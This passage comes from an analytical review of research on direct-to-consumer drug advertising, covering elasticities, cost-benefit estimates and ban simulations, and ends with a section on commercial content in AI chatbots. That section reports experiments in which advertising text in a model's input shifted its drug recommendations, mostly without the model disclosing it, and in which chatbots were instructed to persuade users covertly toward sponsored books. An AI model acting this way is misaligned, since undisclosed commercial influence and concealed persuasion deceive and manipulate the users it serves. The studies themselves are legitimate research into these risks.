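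| Study | Drugs | Design | Measure of advertising | Outcome | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro (2022) | Antidepressants | Television market borders | Ratings (views) | New prescriptions | 0.031 |
| Shapiro (2018) | Antidepressants | Television market borders | Spending | Prescriptions in the whole class, first month | 0.05 |
| Sinkinson and Starc | Statins | Elections | Number of commercials | One brand's revenue | 0.08 to 0.14 |
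| Dave and Saffer | Four classes | National sales over time | Spending on broadcast advertising | One drug's sales | 0.10 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Five classes | National sales over time | Spending | Sales volume of the whole class | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Alpert and colleagues | Drugs for five conditions | Medicare reform | Ratings (views) | Prescriptions for advertised drugs | 0.54 |

The national studies have the weaker designs, because many things besides advertising change a country's drug sales from month to month. Rosenthal and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of advertising by using the time left on each drug's patent, the date of the FDA's 1997 guidance and the price of television time as instruments. In their regressions for individual brands, the guidance had no significant effect on advertising, so it was little use as an instrument. Their estimate for whole drug classes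 was stable across three versions of the model, but for individual brands the standard error was larger than the estimate in five of six versions.

### Why the raw numbers are not comparable

A brand's elasticity can differ greatly from its class's. The estimates in Sinkinson and Starc's 2017 draft imply that if every statin brand advertised 10% more, each would gain only about 0.2% in revenue, because its own commercials would add 1.4% and its rivals' would take away 1.2%. The 2015 version gives the same result, and unadvertised statins also gained about 0.2%. The elasticity for the whole class is therefore about 0.02, a fifth of what Rosenthal and colleagues found, but this figure is very imprecise because it comes from the difference between two imprecise estimates. Antidepressant brands benefit from their rivals' commercials, so a brand's sales rise more when all brands increase their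 advertising than when it alone does.

The size of the effect also depends on the period measured. Alpert and colleagues compare their own estimate with a figure of 0.05 for antidepressants, which counts only the first month. Including the effect that carries over into later months raises that figure to about 0.16, which is a fairer comparison because their Medicare study measured a lasting increase in advertising. The elections removed commercials only briefly, and patients who already take a statin may keep refilling it during a gap in advertising. Alpert and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their estimate is larger.

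Revenue can also rise without any extra prescriptions. Dave and Saffer found that 10% more broadcast advertising raised a drug's sales by 1% and its price by 0.4%. They attribute about 19% of the growth in drug spending over the period they studied to broadcast advertising, and almost a third of that share to higher prices. Advertising in other media had about half as much effect on sales and prices. Shapiro, however, found no effect of antidepressant advertising on prices.

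### Converting views to dollars

Half of the studies in the table measure advertising by spending, but the highest estimate measures it by views. Suppose that 1% more spending raises views by v% and sales by w%. Then

elasticity per dollar = w

elasticity per view = w / v

The elasticity per view is therefore 1/v times the elasticity per dollar. Alpert and colleagues took this ratio from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Sethuraman and colleagues, in which elasticities per view were on average 2.3 times as large as elasticities per dollar across consumer products. Dividing the per-view elasticity of 0.54 by 2.3 gives a per-dollar elasticity of 0.23. The same division reduces the study's lower bound of 0.34 to 0.45 to between 0.14 and 0.19.

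A ratio of 2.3 implies that 1% more spending buys 0.43% more views. That could happen if companies buy the best slots first, or if they bid up the price of airtime. But bulk discounts have the opposite effect. A company that adds a few local commercials may also pay the same per viewer as before, in which case the two elasticities are equal. Alpert and colleagues could not check the ratio for drugs because their data lack spending figures for most local commercials.

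The ratio may reflect measurement error as well as the price of airtime. Spending is a poor measure of what people saw, and this kind of error usually makes an estimated effect too small. The 0.23 figure is therefore a rough guess, and the true elasticity per dollar could be closer to 0.54.

Alpert and colleagues write that the conversion largely reconciles their result with earlier ones. It does not reconcile their result with the lowest estimate in the table, because that estimate also measures advertising by ratings. After both are converted, their estimate is 0.23, still 17 times the lowest estimate of 0.013.

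### What 10% more advertising adds

Suppose that patients fill 1,000 new prescriptions for a type of drug each month and that companies arrange for people to see 10% more commercials. At an elasticity of 0.031, patients fill about 3 more new prescriptions a month. At 0.54, they fill about 54 more. (The higher elasticity comes from all prescriptions, including refills, so applying it to new ones is an approximation.)

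This gap remains after accounting for statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval around 0.54 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.93, or 16 to 93 extra prescriptions, so even its lower end is five times the lowest estimate.

A company could not settle the question from its monthly totals. If patients start treatment independently of one another, a monthly count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32 from chance alone. An increase of three prescriptions would be undetectable, and even an increase of 54 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

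Another way to judge the size of these effects is to compare them with price cuts. Earlier research cited by Alpert and colleagues found that a 10% cut in what patients pay raises drug use by 2% to 6%. By their estimate of advertising's effect, 10% more advertising therefore raises drug use as much as a price cut of 9% to 27%, or $1.80 to $5.40 for a patient who pays $20 per prescription. By the lowest estimate in the table, it raises use as much as a cut of 10 to 31 cents on the same prescription.

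### One prescription for every 71 viewers

Alpert and colleagues also express their estimate of 0.014 prescriptions per view as one more prescription filled for every 71 people who each see one more advertisement. This figure is easy to misread and depends on several assumptions.

Someone who collects a drug every month fills three prescriptions a quarter, so prescriptions can outnumber patients. In the same study, seeing one more commercial per quarter raised the share of people using a drug by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. That is one additional person in treatment for every 170 to 330 people who each see one more commercial per quarter.

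The study's ratings cover everyone aged 2 to 64, but its prescriptions are for people aged 40 to 60, who probably watch more television than children do. If the older group saw twice as many of the additional commercials, the number would be 142 instead of 71. The elasticity would not change as long as views rose by the same percentage in both groups.

Even without these problems, the number would be imprecise, because the standard error implies a range of about 42 to 240 people. The study's lower estimate of 0.008 prescriptions per view gives 125 people.

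Finally, the claim assumes every view is equally effective. Before the reform, the average person saw 4.28 commercials per condition each quarter and filled 0.11 prescriptions for the advertised drugs. If each view produced 0.014 prescriptions, advertising would account for 0.06 of the 0.11, or more than half. That is hard to believe for high blood pressure and diabetes drugs, which people also take widely in countries that ban such advertising. The estimate may be right for a few additional commercials but wrong for the average one.

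### Drugs and ordinary goods

Outside medicine, the best evidence suggests that television advertising has smaller effects than researchers used to think. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated its effect on the sales of 288 brands of packaged goods. The elasticities were substantially smaller than in earlier research, and many were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. A little more advertising would have lost money for more than 80% of the brands, and only a third made money on their advertising overall.

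Makers of packaged goods spend heavily on advertising, and most of them seem to spend too much. These results weaken the common argument that drug companies would not spend billions on commercials unless the commercials worked.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (2019), attributes the higher figures in older work to publication bias. If researchers or journals discard small and insignificant estimates, the average of the published ones will be too high, and so will the result of a meta-analysis based on them. To avoid this, Shapiro and colleagues set out rules for choosing the brands and reported every estimate, whatever its sign, size or significance.

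Nobody has done the same for the drug studies in the table. There are few of them, and the researchers mostly chose heavily advertised drugs. Rosenthal and colleagues, for instance, picked only classes with at least one heavily advertised product. The factor of 2.3 comes from a meta-analysis of published studies, so publication bias would distort it if that bias inflated one kind of elasticity more than the other.

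A small elasticity can still be profitable if a drug's sales are large compared with its advertising:

additional sales per additional dollar of advertising = elasticity × sales / advertising

Rosenthal and colleagues applied an elasticity of 0.10 to two drug classes. In 1998, proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, had sales of $4.2 billion and consumer advertising of $50 million. Companies then spent $30 million more on advertising, which by this estimate brought in $252 million, or about eight times its cost. Nasal sprays had sales of $726 million and advertising of $83 million, and another $32 million of advertising brought in an estimated $26 million. Industry officials told the researchers they aimed for a return of four to five times the cost. The calculation assumes that sales in both classes respond equally to advertising, which the study did not test.

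### Why a ban is not a large version of a 10% cut

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change, and the effect of a large one depends on the shape of the curve relating prescriptions to advertising. If the elasticity is 0.10, cutting advertising by 10% reduces prescriptions by about 1%. If every commercial has the same effect, a ban reduces prescriptions by 10%. If instead the elasticity stays constant as advertising falls, cutting 90% of advertising reduces prescriptions by 21%, cutting 99% reduces them by 37%, and a complete ban eliminates them, which is absurd. Data on small changes can't show which curve is closer to the truth.

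The same problem affects estimates of how much advertising has added to drug spending. Alpert and colleagues attributed 31% of the growth in spending from 1997 to 2010 to advertising, but urged caution. They applied an elasticity estimated from an 8% difference in ad views to a period in which advertising spending more than quadrupled.

A ban would also stop all brands' advertising at once, and companies would change their other marketing in response. *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Dynamic Equilibrium* (Dubois and Pakes, 2026) accounts for both in a model of US drugs for high cholesterol, asthma, depression and ulcers, using sales data from 2002 to 2014.

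The model gives each drug a "perceived quality", which is the part of its popularity that price and other recorded features do not explain. Promotion changes it from quarter to quarter:

quality now = ρ × quality last quarter + β × [log(1 + detailing) + log(1 + consumer advertising)] + other factors

The estimates of ρ imply that 74% to 86% of a gain in perceived quality remains after a year. Each company in the model chooses how much to spend on consumer advertising and detailing, based on the returns it has seen from them. To simulate a ban on consumer advertising, Dubois and Pakes set it to zero and let companies choose their detailing spending again.

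| Market | Change in detailing | Change in industry profit | Share of people with the condition who take a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | −9% | −12% | 42.6% to 41.2% |
| Asthma | −7% | −31% | 31.1% to 28.4% |
| Depression | −66% | −13% | 44.8% to 43.0% |
| Ulcers | −72% | −5% | 60.8% to 60.4% |

Companies cut detailing because the two kinds of promotion support each other. A commercial leads a patient to ask about a drug, and a sales visit helps ensure that the doctor knows about it, so a visit earns less when fewer patients ask. The simulated fall in treatment therefore combines the effects of less advertising and less detailing. For cholesterol drugs, the number of patients falls by about 3%, close to the 2% in Sinkinson and Starc's simulation for statins, which held detailing fixed.

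Two findings cast doubt on the detailing results. First, with advertising allowed, the model predicts 24% less detailing for asthma drugs than companies did, and 17% less for cholesterol drugs. Both errors are larger than the ban's predicted effect in those markets. The model fits much better for depression and ulcer drugs, where it predicts the largest cuts. Second, Shapiro found no break in the national trend in antidepressant detailing when television advertising rose sharply around 1999. If removing the commercials would cut detailing by two-thirds, their arrival should have raised it noticeably. However, companies ran advertising and detailing separately at the time, so they may have been slow to adjust.

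The model also predicts that a ban would raise generics' profits by 4% to 8% in all four markets. But the Medicare and election studies, both natural experiments, found that advertising increased the use of unadvertised drugs. The results differ because Dubois and Pakes assume that a company's promotion raises the perceived quality of only its own drug, so in their model a commercial can take patients from a generic but cannot bring it new ones. If spillovers to unadvertised drugs are as large as the natural experiments suggest, a ban would reduce the use of generics too, and total treatment would fall by more than the model predicts.

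## Whether the added treatment helps patients

Suppose a campaign leads 1,000 more people to start a drug. The campaign improved their health if they had an untreated illness that the drug controls, but if they were tired or sad for reasons the drug does not address, they had side effects and paid for a drug that did not help. The elasticity is the same in both cases, so to judge the campaign we also need to know how the additional patients fared, how they would have fared without the campaign, and what their treatment cost.

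Two studies have estimated the benefits and costs in dollars, and both found that the benefits were larger. They differ widely in the size of the margin and the assumptions behind it.

### Antidepressants and days of work

Shapiro's border study of antidepressant advertising also measured how many days of work employees missed, which is the main outcome of depression available in the data. According to Shapiro, a 10% increase in advertising led to $32 million of additional new prescriptions, followed by reductions in absence worth about $770 million. Sales are a poor measure of the benefit because a misleading advertisement can sell people a drug that does little for them, and insured patients pay only part of the price.

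The regression is

days missed per month = −0.138 × log(1 + advertising in the past six months) + effect of current advertising + constant for each person + constant for each border and month + error

A 10% increase in advertising therefore reduces absence by 0.138 × log(1.1), or 0.013 days per employee per month. This is about six minutes of an eight-hour day, and average absence is 2.9 days. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.256 to −0.020. If the dollar value changes in proportion, the benefit is between about $110 million and $1.4 billion. Even the lower figure is more than three times the cost of the prescriptions. The benefit would still exceed the cost if we added a tenth of the industry's antidepressant advertising budget, which is at most about $40 million a year.

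Two details in Shapiro's online appendix suggest that the effect is real. The reduction came entirely from the employees who missed the most work, as we would expect if it came from people with serious depression. The estimate also grew as the measure of past advertising covered more months, which is consistent with the drugs taking 6 to 12 weeks to work fully, but the growth was well within the margin of error.

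However, the estimate is too large for the additional prescriptions to explain. In the median border county, 8.4% of people in the data had an antidepressant prescription. If 10% more advertising raised that share by 0.3%, the same percentage by which it raised new prescriptions, it added about 26 users per 100,000 people. By the estimate above, 100,000 employees would have worked about 1,300 more days a month. To account for that increase, each additional user would have had to work 50 more days a month, which is impossible. Even at the low end of the interval, each would have had to work about seven more days a month.

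Some of the effect may not have come from the drug. In a comment on economist David Henderson's Econlib post about the study, Shapiro said that therapy was one possible channel, but that the data could not separate the channels. The published version found no effect on therapist visits, so therapy is an unlikely explanation. The true effect is probably near the low end of the interval or below it.

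The treatment could be worthwhile even if its effect were much smaller than the study estimated. A prescription cost about $57 in the median border county, so for someone who earns $150 a day, preventing half a day of absence would more than cover that. The study is therefore better evidence that the additional prescriptions were worth their price than that they returned 24 times their cost. They would not have been worth their price if the true fall in absence were less than a twenty-fourth of the estimate, or if the drugs caused enough harm that the study did not measure.

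Advertising did not increase the adverse effects recorded in the insurance claims, but patients may not report milder ones, such as headaches, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The summary also mentions a possible unmeasured benefit, which is that some patients may feel better or work better even if they miss just as many days of work. Henderson adds that wages overstate the gain from fewer missed days if people value their time off, though a day at home with depression may be worth little to them. He also notes that part of what insurers pay for the drug is profit for its maker, and so not a cost to society as a whole.

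### The statin calculation

Alpert and colleagues estimated the lifetime benefit and cost of one additional statin advertisement viewed by a person aged 40 to 60. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in full health, and valued each at $150,000. Their estimates for cholesterol drugs imply that one additional view

- leads 0.9% of people to start a drug, of whom 57.8% have high adherence
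- raises the share with high adherence by 1.4 percentage points among the 10% of people who already take one.

From a published cost-effectiveness study, they took a lifetime gain of 0.1275 quality-adjusted years for each person who takes a statin properly. The benefit per viewer is then

(0.009 × 0.578 + 0.10 × 0.014) × 0.1275 × $150,000 = $126

Drug spending rises by $2.11 per person per quarter, or $8.42 in the first year. The calculation lowers this to $6.78 a year after that because adherence declines. The total over 20 years is $106, discounted at 3% a year and including five cents for the advertisement. The net gain is about $21 per viewer.

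The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $126 | $106 | +$21 |
| A year in full health is worth $100,000 | $84 | $106 | −$21 |
| Only 32% of new patients have high adherence | $82 | $106 | −$24 |
| Advertising does not improve existing patients' adherence | $99 | $106 | −$6 |
| Drug prices halve after the first year | $126 | $57 | +$69 |

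The result reverses if a year in full health is worth less than about $125,000 or if fewer than 46% of the new patients have high adherence. The 32% in the table is the study's own figure for all five conditions and, as explained earlier, is probably too low. The result also depends on the health gain, which is an average for a large expansion of statin use. If people who start statins because of advertising have a lower risk of heart disease and gain 16% less, the benefit no longer covers the cost.

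Alpert and colleagues also reduced later costs, but not later benefits, to account for declining adherence. This is correct if the published health gain already reflects the decline. If it doesn't, the benefit falls to about $103.

Other assumptions make the advertising look worse than it probably was. The calculation leaves out the hospital care that statins prevent and any benefit to patients who take them irregularly. It also leaves out the fall in prices after Lipitor lost its patent in 2011, which matters most because $97 of the $106 is spending after the first year. If prices halved, the benefit would exceed the cost even with a year of health valued at $100,000.

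The published gain of $21 has no confidence interval. The interval for the cost alone is about $46 to $165, though an error in the number of new patients would usually move the cost and the benefit in the same direction. At 2004 to 2010 prices, the two are too close to show whether the benefit exceeded the cost. The case for statin advertising is much stronger with cheap generics. Alpert and colleagues caution that statins are among the most cost-effective treatments, so their result is probably an upper bound for other drugs.

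### Drugs that add little to existing treatments

Most drugs that are heavily advertised are not large improvements on their alternatives. *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising* (Patel, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) identified 81 of the most advertised drugs in the United States between 2015 and 2021, and found ratings for 73 of them from at least one health agency in Canada, France or Germany. At least one agency rated 20 of the 73, or 27%, as a moderate or greater improvement over existing treatments. The other 53 accounted for $15.9 billion of the $22.3 billion companies spent on television advertising for the rated drugs.

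The 27% may be too high, because the researchers used each drug's most favourable rating. They suggest that companies have more reason to promote lesser drugs, because doctors would prescribe a major advance without advertising. They couldn't test this, because they did not include unadvertised drugs. Among the advertised drugs, companies spent more on the typical high-value drug ($338 million) than on the typical low-value one ($232 million).

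These ratings compare a drug with other treatments, but many patients who start treatment because of advertising would otherwise have had none. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is among the most advertised drugs in the low-value group. It may add little for a smoker who would otherwise use another effective treatment, but a lot for one who would otherwise keep smoking. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence against advertising that moves patients from one drug to another than against advertising that leads untreated patients to start treatment. They are also of little use in judging the benefit to patients who respond to a commercial but are prescribed a generic.

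### Testosterone

Advertising for testosterone expanded a market in which much of the treatment was already questionable. Regulators approved the drug for men whose testicles or pituitary gland do not work properly, but many men took it for tiredness or for the normal decline of testosterone with age. A later trial in older men with low testosterone found moderate improvements in sexual function and mood, but none in vitality or walking distance. Studies of the drug's cardiovascular risk conflicted.

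*Association Between Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Testosterone Testing and Initiation* (Layton, Kim and colleagues, 2017) compared television ratings with the insurance claims of 17.2 million men in 75 media markets from 2009 to 2013. The table shows monthly numbers per 10,000 men.

| Outcome | Average | Change with one more advertisement per household | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blood test for testosterone | 24.6 | +0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
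| Started testosterone | 7.6 | +0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Started without a recent test | 2.4 | +0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

About two in five of the men who started treatment because of advertising did so without a recent blood test, contrary to treatment guidelines. Among all men who started, the share was about a third, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the men who responded to advertising were less likely to have been tested than the rest.

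This study's causal evidence is weaker than that of the border studies. Like the asthma study described earlier, it compared areas and months, not individuals. The researchers found the association when they allowed two months between the advertising and the treatment, but not one month or three. If advertising were the cause, we would expect its effect to spread over several months, since some men see a doctor sooner than others. Total advertising was also not associated with starting treatment in 2012 and 2013, although unbranded "low T" commercials, which promote awareness of low testosterone and are not regulated by the FDA, still were. The study gives good reason for concern about who responded to the advertising, but doesn't reliably show how many did.

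### Drugs withdrawn for safety

Companies have also advertised drugs that turned out to be dangerous, such as Vioxx. Tegaserod, the one drug whose use rose in Canada in the study by Law and colleagues, later left the market too. The harm due to the advertising is

additional users × (risk with the drug − risk with what they would otherwise have taken)

Suppose a million people take a painkiller that causes one extra heart attack for every 200 users, and 100,000 of them take it because of advertising. The drug causes 5,000 extra heart attacks, and advertising accounts for 500 of them. Advertising accounts for fewer than 500 if some of those 100,000 people would otherwise have taken another painkiller with similar risks.

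Rare side effects often become apparent only after many people have taken a drug, so advertising a drug at launch exposes more patients before anyone knows the risks. Looking only at withdrawn drugs exaggerates this danger, because it leaves out the advertised drugs that proved safe. But the favourable results for antidepressants and statins reflect almost none of it, because doctors had prescribed both types of drug for years before the periods studied. Those results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of advertising a new drug.

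### What decides the balance

Whether added treatment helps patients depends heavily on how many people lack treatment they need. Surveys cited by Shapiro suggest that only about half of people who have had a depression-related disorder ever received professional treatment, so an antidepressant campaign can reach many people who would benefit. The rate at which American men started testosterone treatment nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2011, from 20 to 76 per 10,000 a year, and much of the growth was among men with no clear medical reason for it. More advertising in such a market is likely to add patients who have little to gain.

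Price determines how many unsuitable patients a campaign can bring in and still do more good than harm. If treatment costs C per patient, including the burden of side effects, and is worth B to those it helps, the campaign breaks even when

share of additional patients who benefit = C / B

If the treatment is worth $5,000 to each patient it helps, one in ten patients has to benefit to justify a cost of $500 per patient, and four in five to justify a cost of $4,000. A cheap generic therefore makes advertising much easier to justify, provided that side effects are mild and the additional patients receive the generic, as many did in the Medicare study.

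Doctors are partly responsible for this. Alpert and colleagues describe the doctor as a "learned intermediary" between the advertisement and the patient. A doctor can prescribe something cheaper than the advertised brand or refuse to prescribe at all. There is good evidence that doctors substitute other drugs. Unadvertised generics gain from brand advertising, and the actors who asked for Paxil often received another antidepressant.

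Doctors' refusal to prescribe is a weaker safeguard. In an editorial on the testosterone study, quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), Kravitz wrote that patients respond to advertising "and physicians respond to patients." In the trial by Kravitz and colleagues, when patients asked for Paxil by name, doctors prescribed about as often for the milder condition as for major depression. If patients are split evenly between the two conditions, those with the milder one receive about half the prescriptions when everyone asks for Paxil, compared with a quarter when nobody asks for medication.

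Substituting another drug is probably easier for a doctor than refusing to prescribe, because refusal disappoints a patient who came in expecting treatment. For some drugs, an objective test can make refusal easier. For example, a blood test can show that a man's testosterone is normal, but only if the doctor orders one. An insurer can require the result before it pays.

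## What experiments show about commercial content in AI answers

A television commercial leads to a prescription only through doctors and insurers. People often use AI chatbots earlier, while they are still working out what is wrong and what might help. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. Commercial content can reach these people as an advertisement, or it can change the answer itself, much as a sales visit can change what a doctor recommends.

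### Advertising in AI products in December 2026

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, they were running in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a seventh of what drug companies spent on US television advertising in 2025. Users on the Free and Go plans see the advertisements, which OpenAI matches to the current conversation, not to past chats, according to Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). Google also shows advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and extended these advertisements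 from phones to desktop computers in May 2025.

OpenAI restricts health advertising more than US law does. Under its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, the company accepts medical advertisements only from US advertisers it has approved case by case, and only in nine categories: hospitals and urgent care, health insurance, dental care, eye care, diagnostic tests, supplements, consumer health devices and apps, minor cosmetic procedures, and disease awareness campaigns.

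Prescription drugs are not on the list, although OpenAI does not ban them by name. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also bar prescription-only medicines from ChatGPT's product listings. Drug makers therefore have no clear way to run branded advertisements in ChatGPT, but they may be able to advertise indirectly through disease awareness campaigns, like the unbranded "low T" commercials on television. The rules also exclude government bodies, including their public service announcements, so a state health department could not run a vaccination campaign in ChatGPT like the ones researchers have tested on Facebook.

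Until April 2026, OpenAI blocked advertisements from all conversations that sought medical advice. It now blocks them only from sensitive conversations, such as those about a sensitive health condition that the user, a relative or a close friend has. An advertisement could therefore appear with the answer to a general question about how statins work, but should not appear when users ask about their own serious heart disease.

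SE Ranking, a company that sells advertising-tracking software, examined 50,006 commercial prompts in July. It found advertisements in ChatGPT on 28.7% of health care prompts, slightly more than the 25.9% for all topics. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, the health care figure was 2.6%. The ChatGPT and AI Mode figures come from different sets of prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Because the prompts were commercial queries rather than personal health conversations, the figures cannot establish whether OpenAI followed its own rules. Hospitals have also started to advertise in ChatGPT. In November, the marketing company WebMD Ignite announced a first cardiology campaign there for an academic medical centre.

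Some AI tools for doctors also carry drug advertising. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions, is free for US doctors and has relied on advertising for its revenue, including ads from drug companies.

### Three forms, and content nobody paid for

The experiments of 2026 tested three forms of commercial content, which differ in what the model receives:

- *A labelled advertisement beside the answer.* The model writes its answer without the advertisement, and the company displays the two together. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's advertisements this way, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects advertisements while another writes the replies.
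- *Advertising text that the model reads.* The advertisement is part of the model's input, next to the user's question, but nobody tells the model to act on it.
- *An instruction to promote a product.* The company that runs the chatbot tells the model to favour a sponsor.

An AI system can be instructed to give a sponsored product a prominent position (placement) or to argue for it (persuasion).

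Advertisements are not always kept separate from the text that a model reads. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT users can share an advertisement with the model and ask about it, though in that case the user knows the advertisement is there.

Commercial content can also enter an answer without an advertising deal. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions with links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). OpenAI does not accept advertisements for experimental therapies, but a clinic that offers them may still reach patients if the chatbot cites its website.

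Brand names may have a similar advantage. A study in *Nature Health* found that five leading AI models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially raised costs in a simulation, as Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*. Past marketing is a plausible cause, since there is more text online about heavily promoted brands for models to learn from. But brands also become familiar because they came first or many patients take them, so the preference alone does not show that advertising caused it.

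### Labelled advertisements

ChatGPT uses labelled advertisements, the form with the least evidence on behaviour. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people where in an answer they would prefer to see an advertisement. The researchers took 258 conversations, wrote a matching advertisement into each answer and varied only whether it appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time, with the advertisement either marked as sponsored or unmarked, and made 18,576 judgements in total.

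People tended to like an answer less when an advertisement in it was easier to notice. Labelling the advertisement as sponsored shifted their preference towards placing it at the end of the answer. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to put labelled advertisements where fewer people will notice them, while its advertisers want them to be noticed.

Ai and colleagues also asked people which advertisement they would be more likely to click if they had to click one. Because people could not answer "neither", their answers don't measure how many users would click an advertisement. The researchers did not measure purchases or compare showing an advertisement with showing none. Every comparison was between two positions.

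### Models that read a drug advertisement

The most relevant experiment for medicine placed advertising text in the model's input. *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026) tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. In some runs, a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, came immediately before the case. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

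Researchers can give a model, unlike a patient, the same case with and without the advertisement, so any consistent difference between the answers is an effect of the advertisement.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that AI models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. The effect varied widely by developer (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*).

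| Models | Change in the share choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| All 12 | +12.7 percentage points |
| Google: three Gemini models | More than +20 points each |
| OpenAI's models | +3 to +18 points |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

The average of 12.7 points therefore depends on which models the researchers included. For a patient who uses one chatbot, the effect on its answers could be nearly zero or almost twice the average. The researchers tested versions from February 2026, so the ranking may not hold for the models people use now.

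In only four of the several hundred pairings of 12 models with 33 cases, the advertisement raised the rate at which the model chose the advertised drug from 0% to 100%. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

Omar and colleagues analysed 258,559 responses, so chance variation in a model's answers to a given case has almost no effect on their results. The results are less certain for other diseases because the study had only 33 cases, and more responses to the same cases add little information about different ones. Trials that randomise whole media markets have the same limitation, since more observations within one market add little information about others.

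The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They mostly shifted recommendations among clinically acceptable treatments. This is better than what happened when actors asked doctors for Paxil, which raised prescribing even for a condition that did not call for an antidepressant. But those doctors could decline to prescribe anything, while the model in the main experiment had to choose one of four drugs. The experiment therefore measured business stealing and could not have detected market expansion, such as the model recommending medication to someone who needs none.

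The influence is also hard to notice when the answer is acceptable. In a subset of responses where the models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change.

Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. This suggests that the models drew on the advertisement, but the comparison exaggerates how much. A response that recommends a drug is likely to mention its advantages, and the advertisement lists the same ones. A better comparison would be with responses that chose the same drug when the models had not read the advertisement.

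Omar and colleagues measured changes in the models' recommendations but did not examine whether those changes affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. Each conversation contained a single question and a single advertisement, and the researchers did not test specialised medical tools. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of the input to ChatGPT's model. If so, the results do not describe ChatGPT's current advertisements. They show what could happen if a company stopped keeping advertisements out of the model's input, or if advertising text reached the model in another way, such as through a web page.

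### Choosing a book from a sponsored assistant

To find out what commercial content does to people's choices, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. Participants would receive the book after the study. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

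- *Search placement.* A conventional search engine moved sponsored books towards the top of the results.
- *Chat placement.* A chatbot showed its suggestions in a row that people could swipe through, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions.
- *Chat persuasion.* The chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- *Persuasion with disclosure.* The researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored".
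- *Concealed persuasion.* The chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models from different developers, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average as appealing as the others. People who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

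| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 9.5% |

With persuasion, participants chose sponsored books about 41 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate was nearly three times that for search placement, but this ratio depends on how well the search engine promoted the books. Theirs hardly promoted them, and commercial search engines may do better. Persuasion raised the rate by 34 points over chat placement, which is a more informative comparison because both conditions used the same interface and differed only in the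 chatbot's instructions.

The difference between chat placement and search placement was 4.4 points and not significant. The standard errors imply an interval of roughly −2 to 10 points, so chat placement could be somewhat more effective than search placement. The study had about 400 people per condition, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, it would have needed about 1,500 to detect a difference of 4.4 points reliably.

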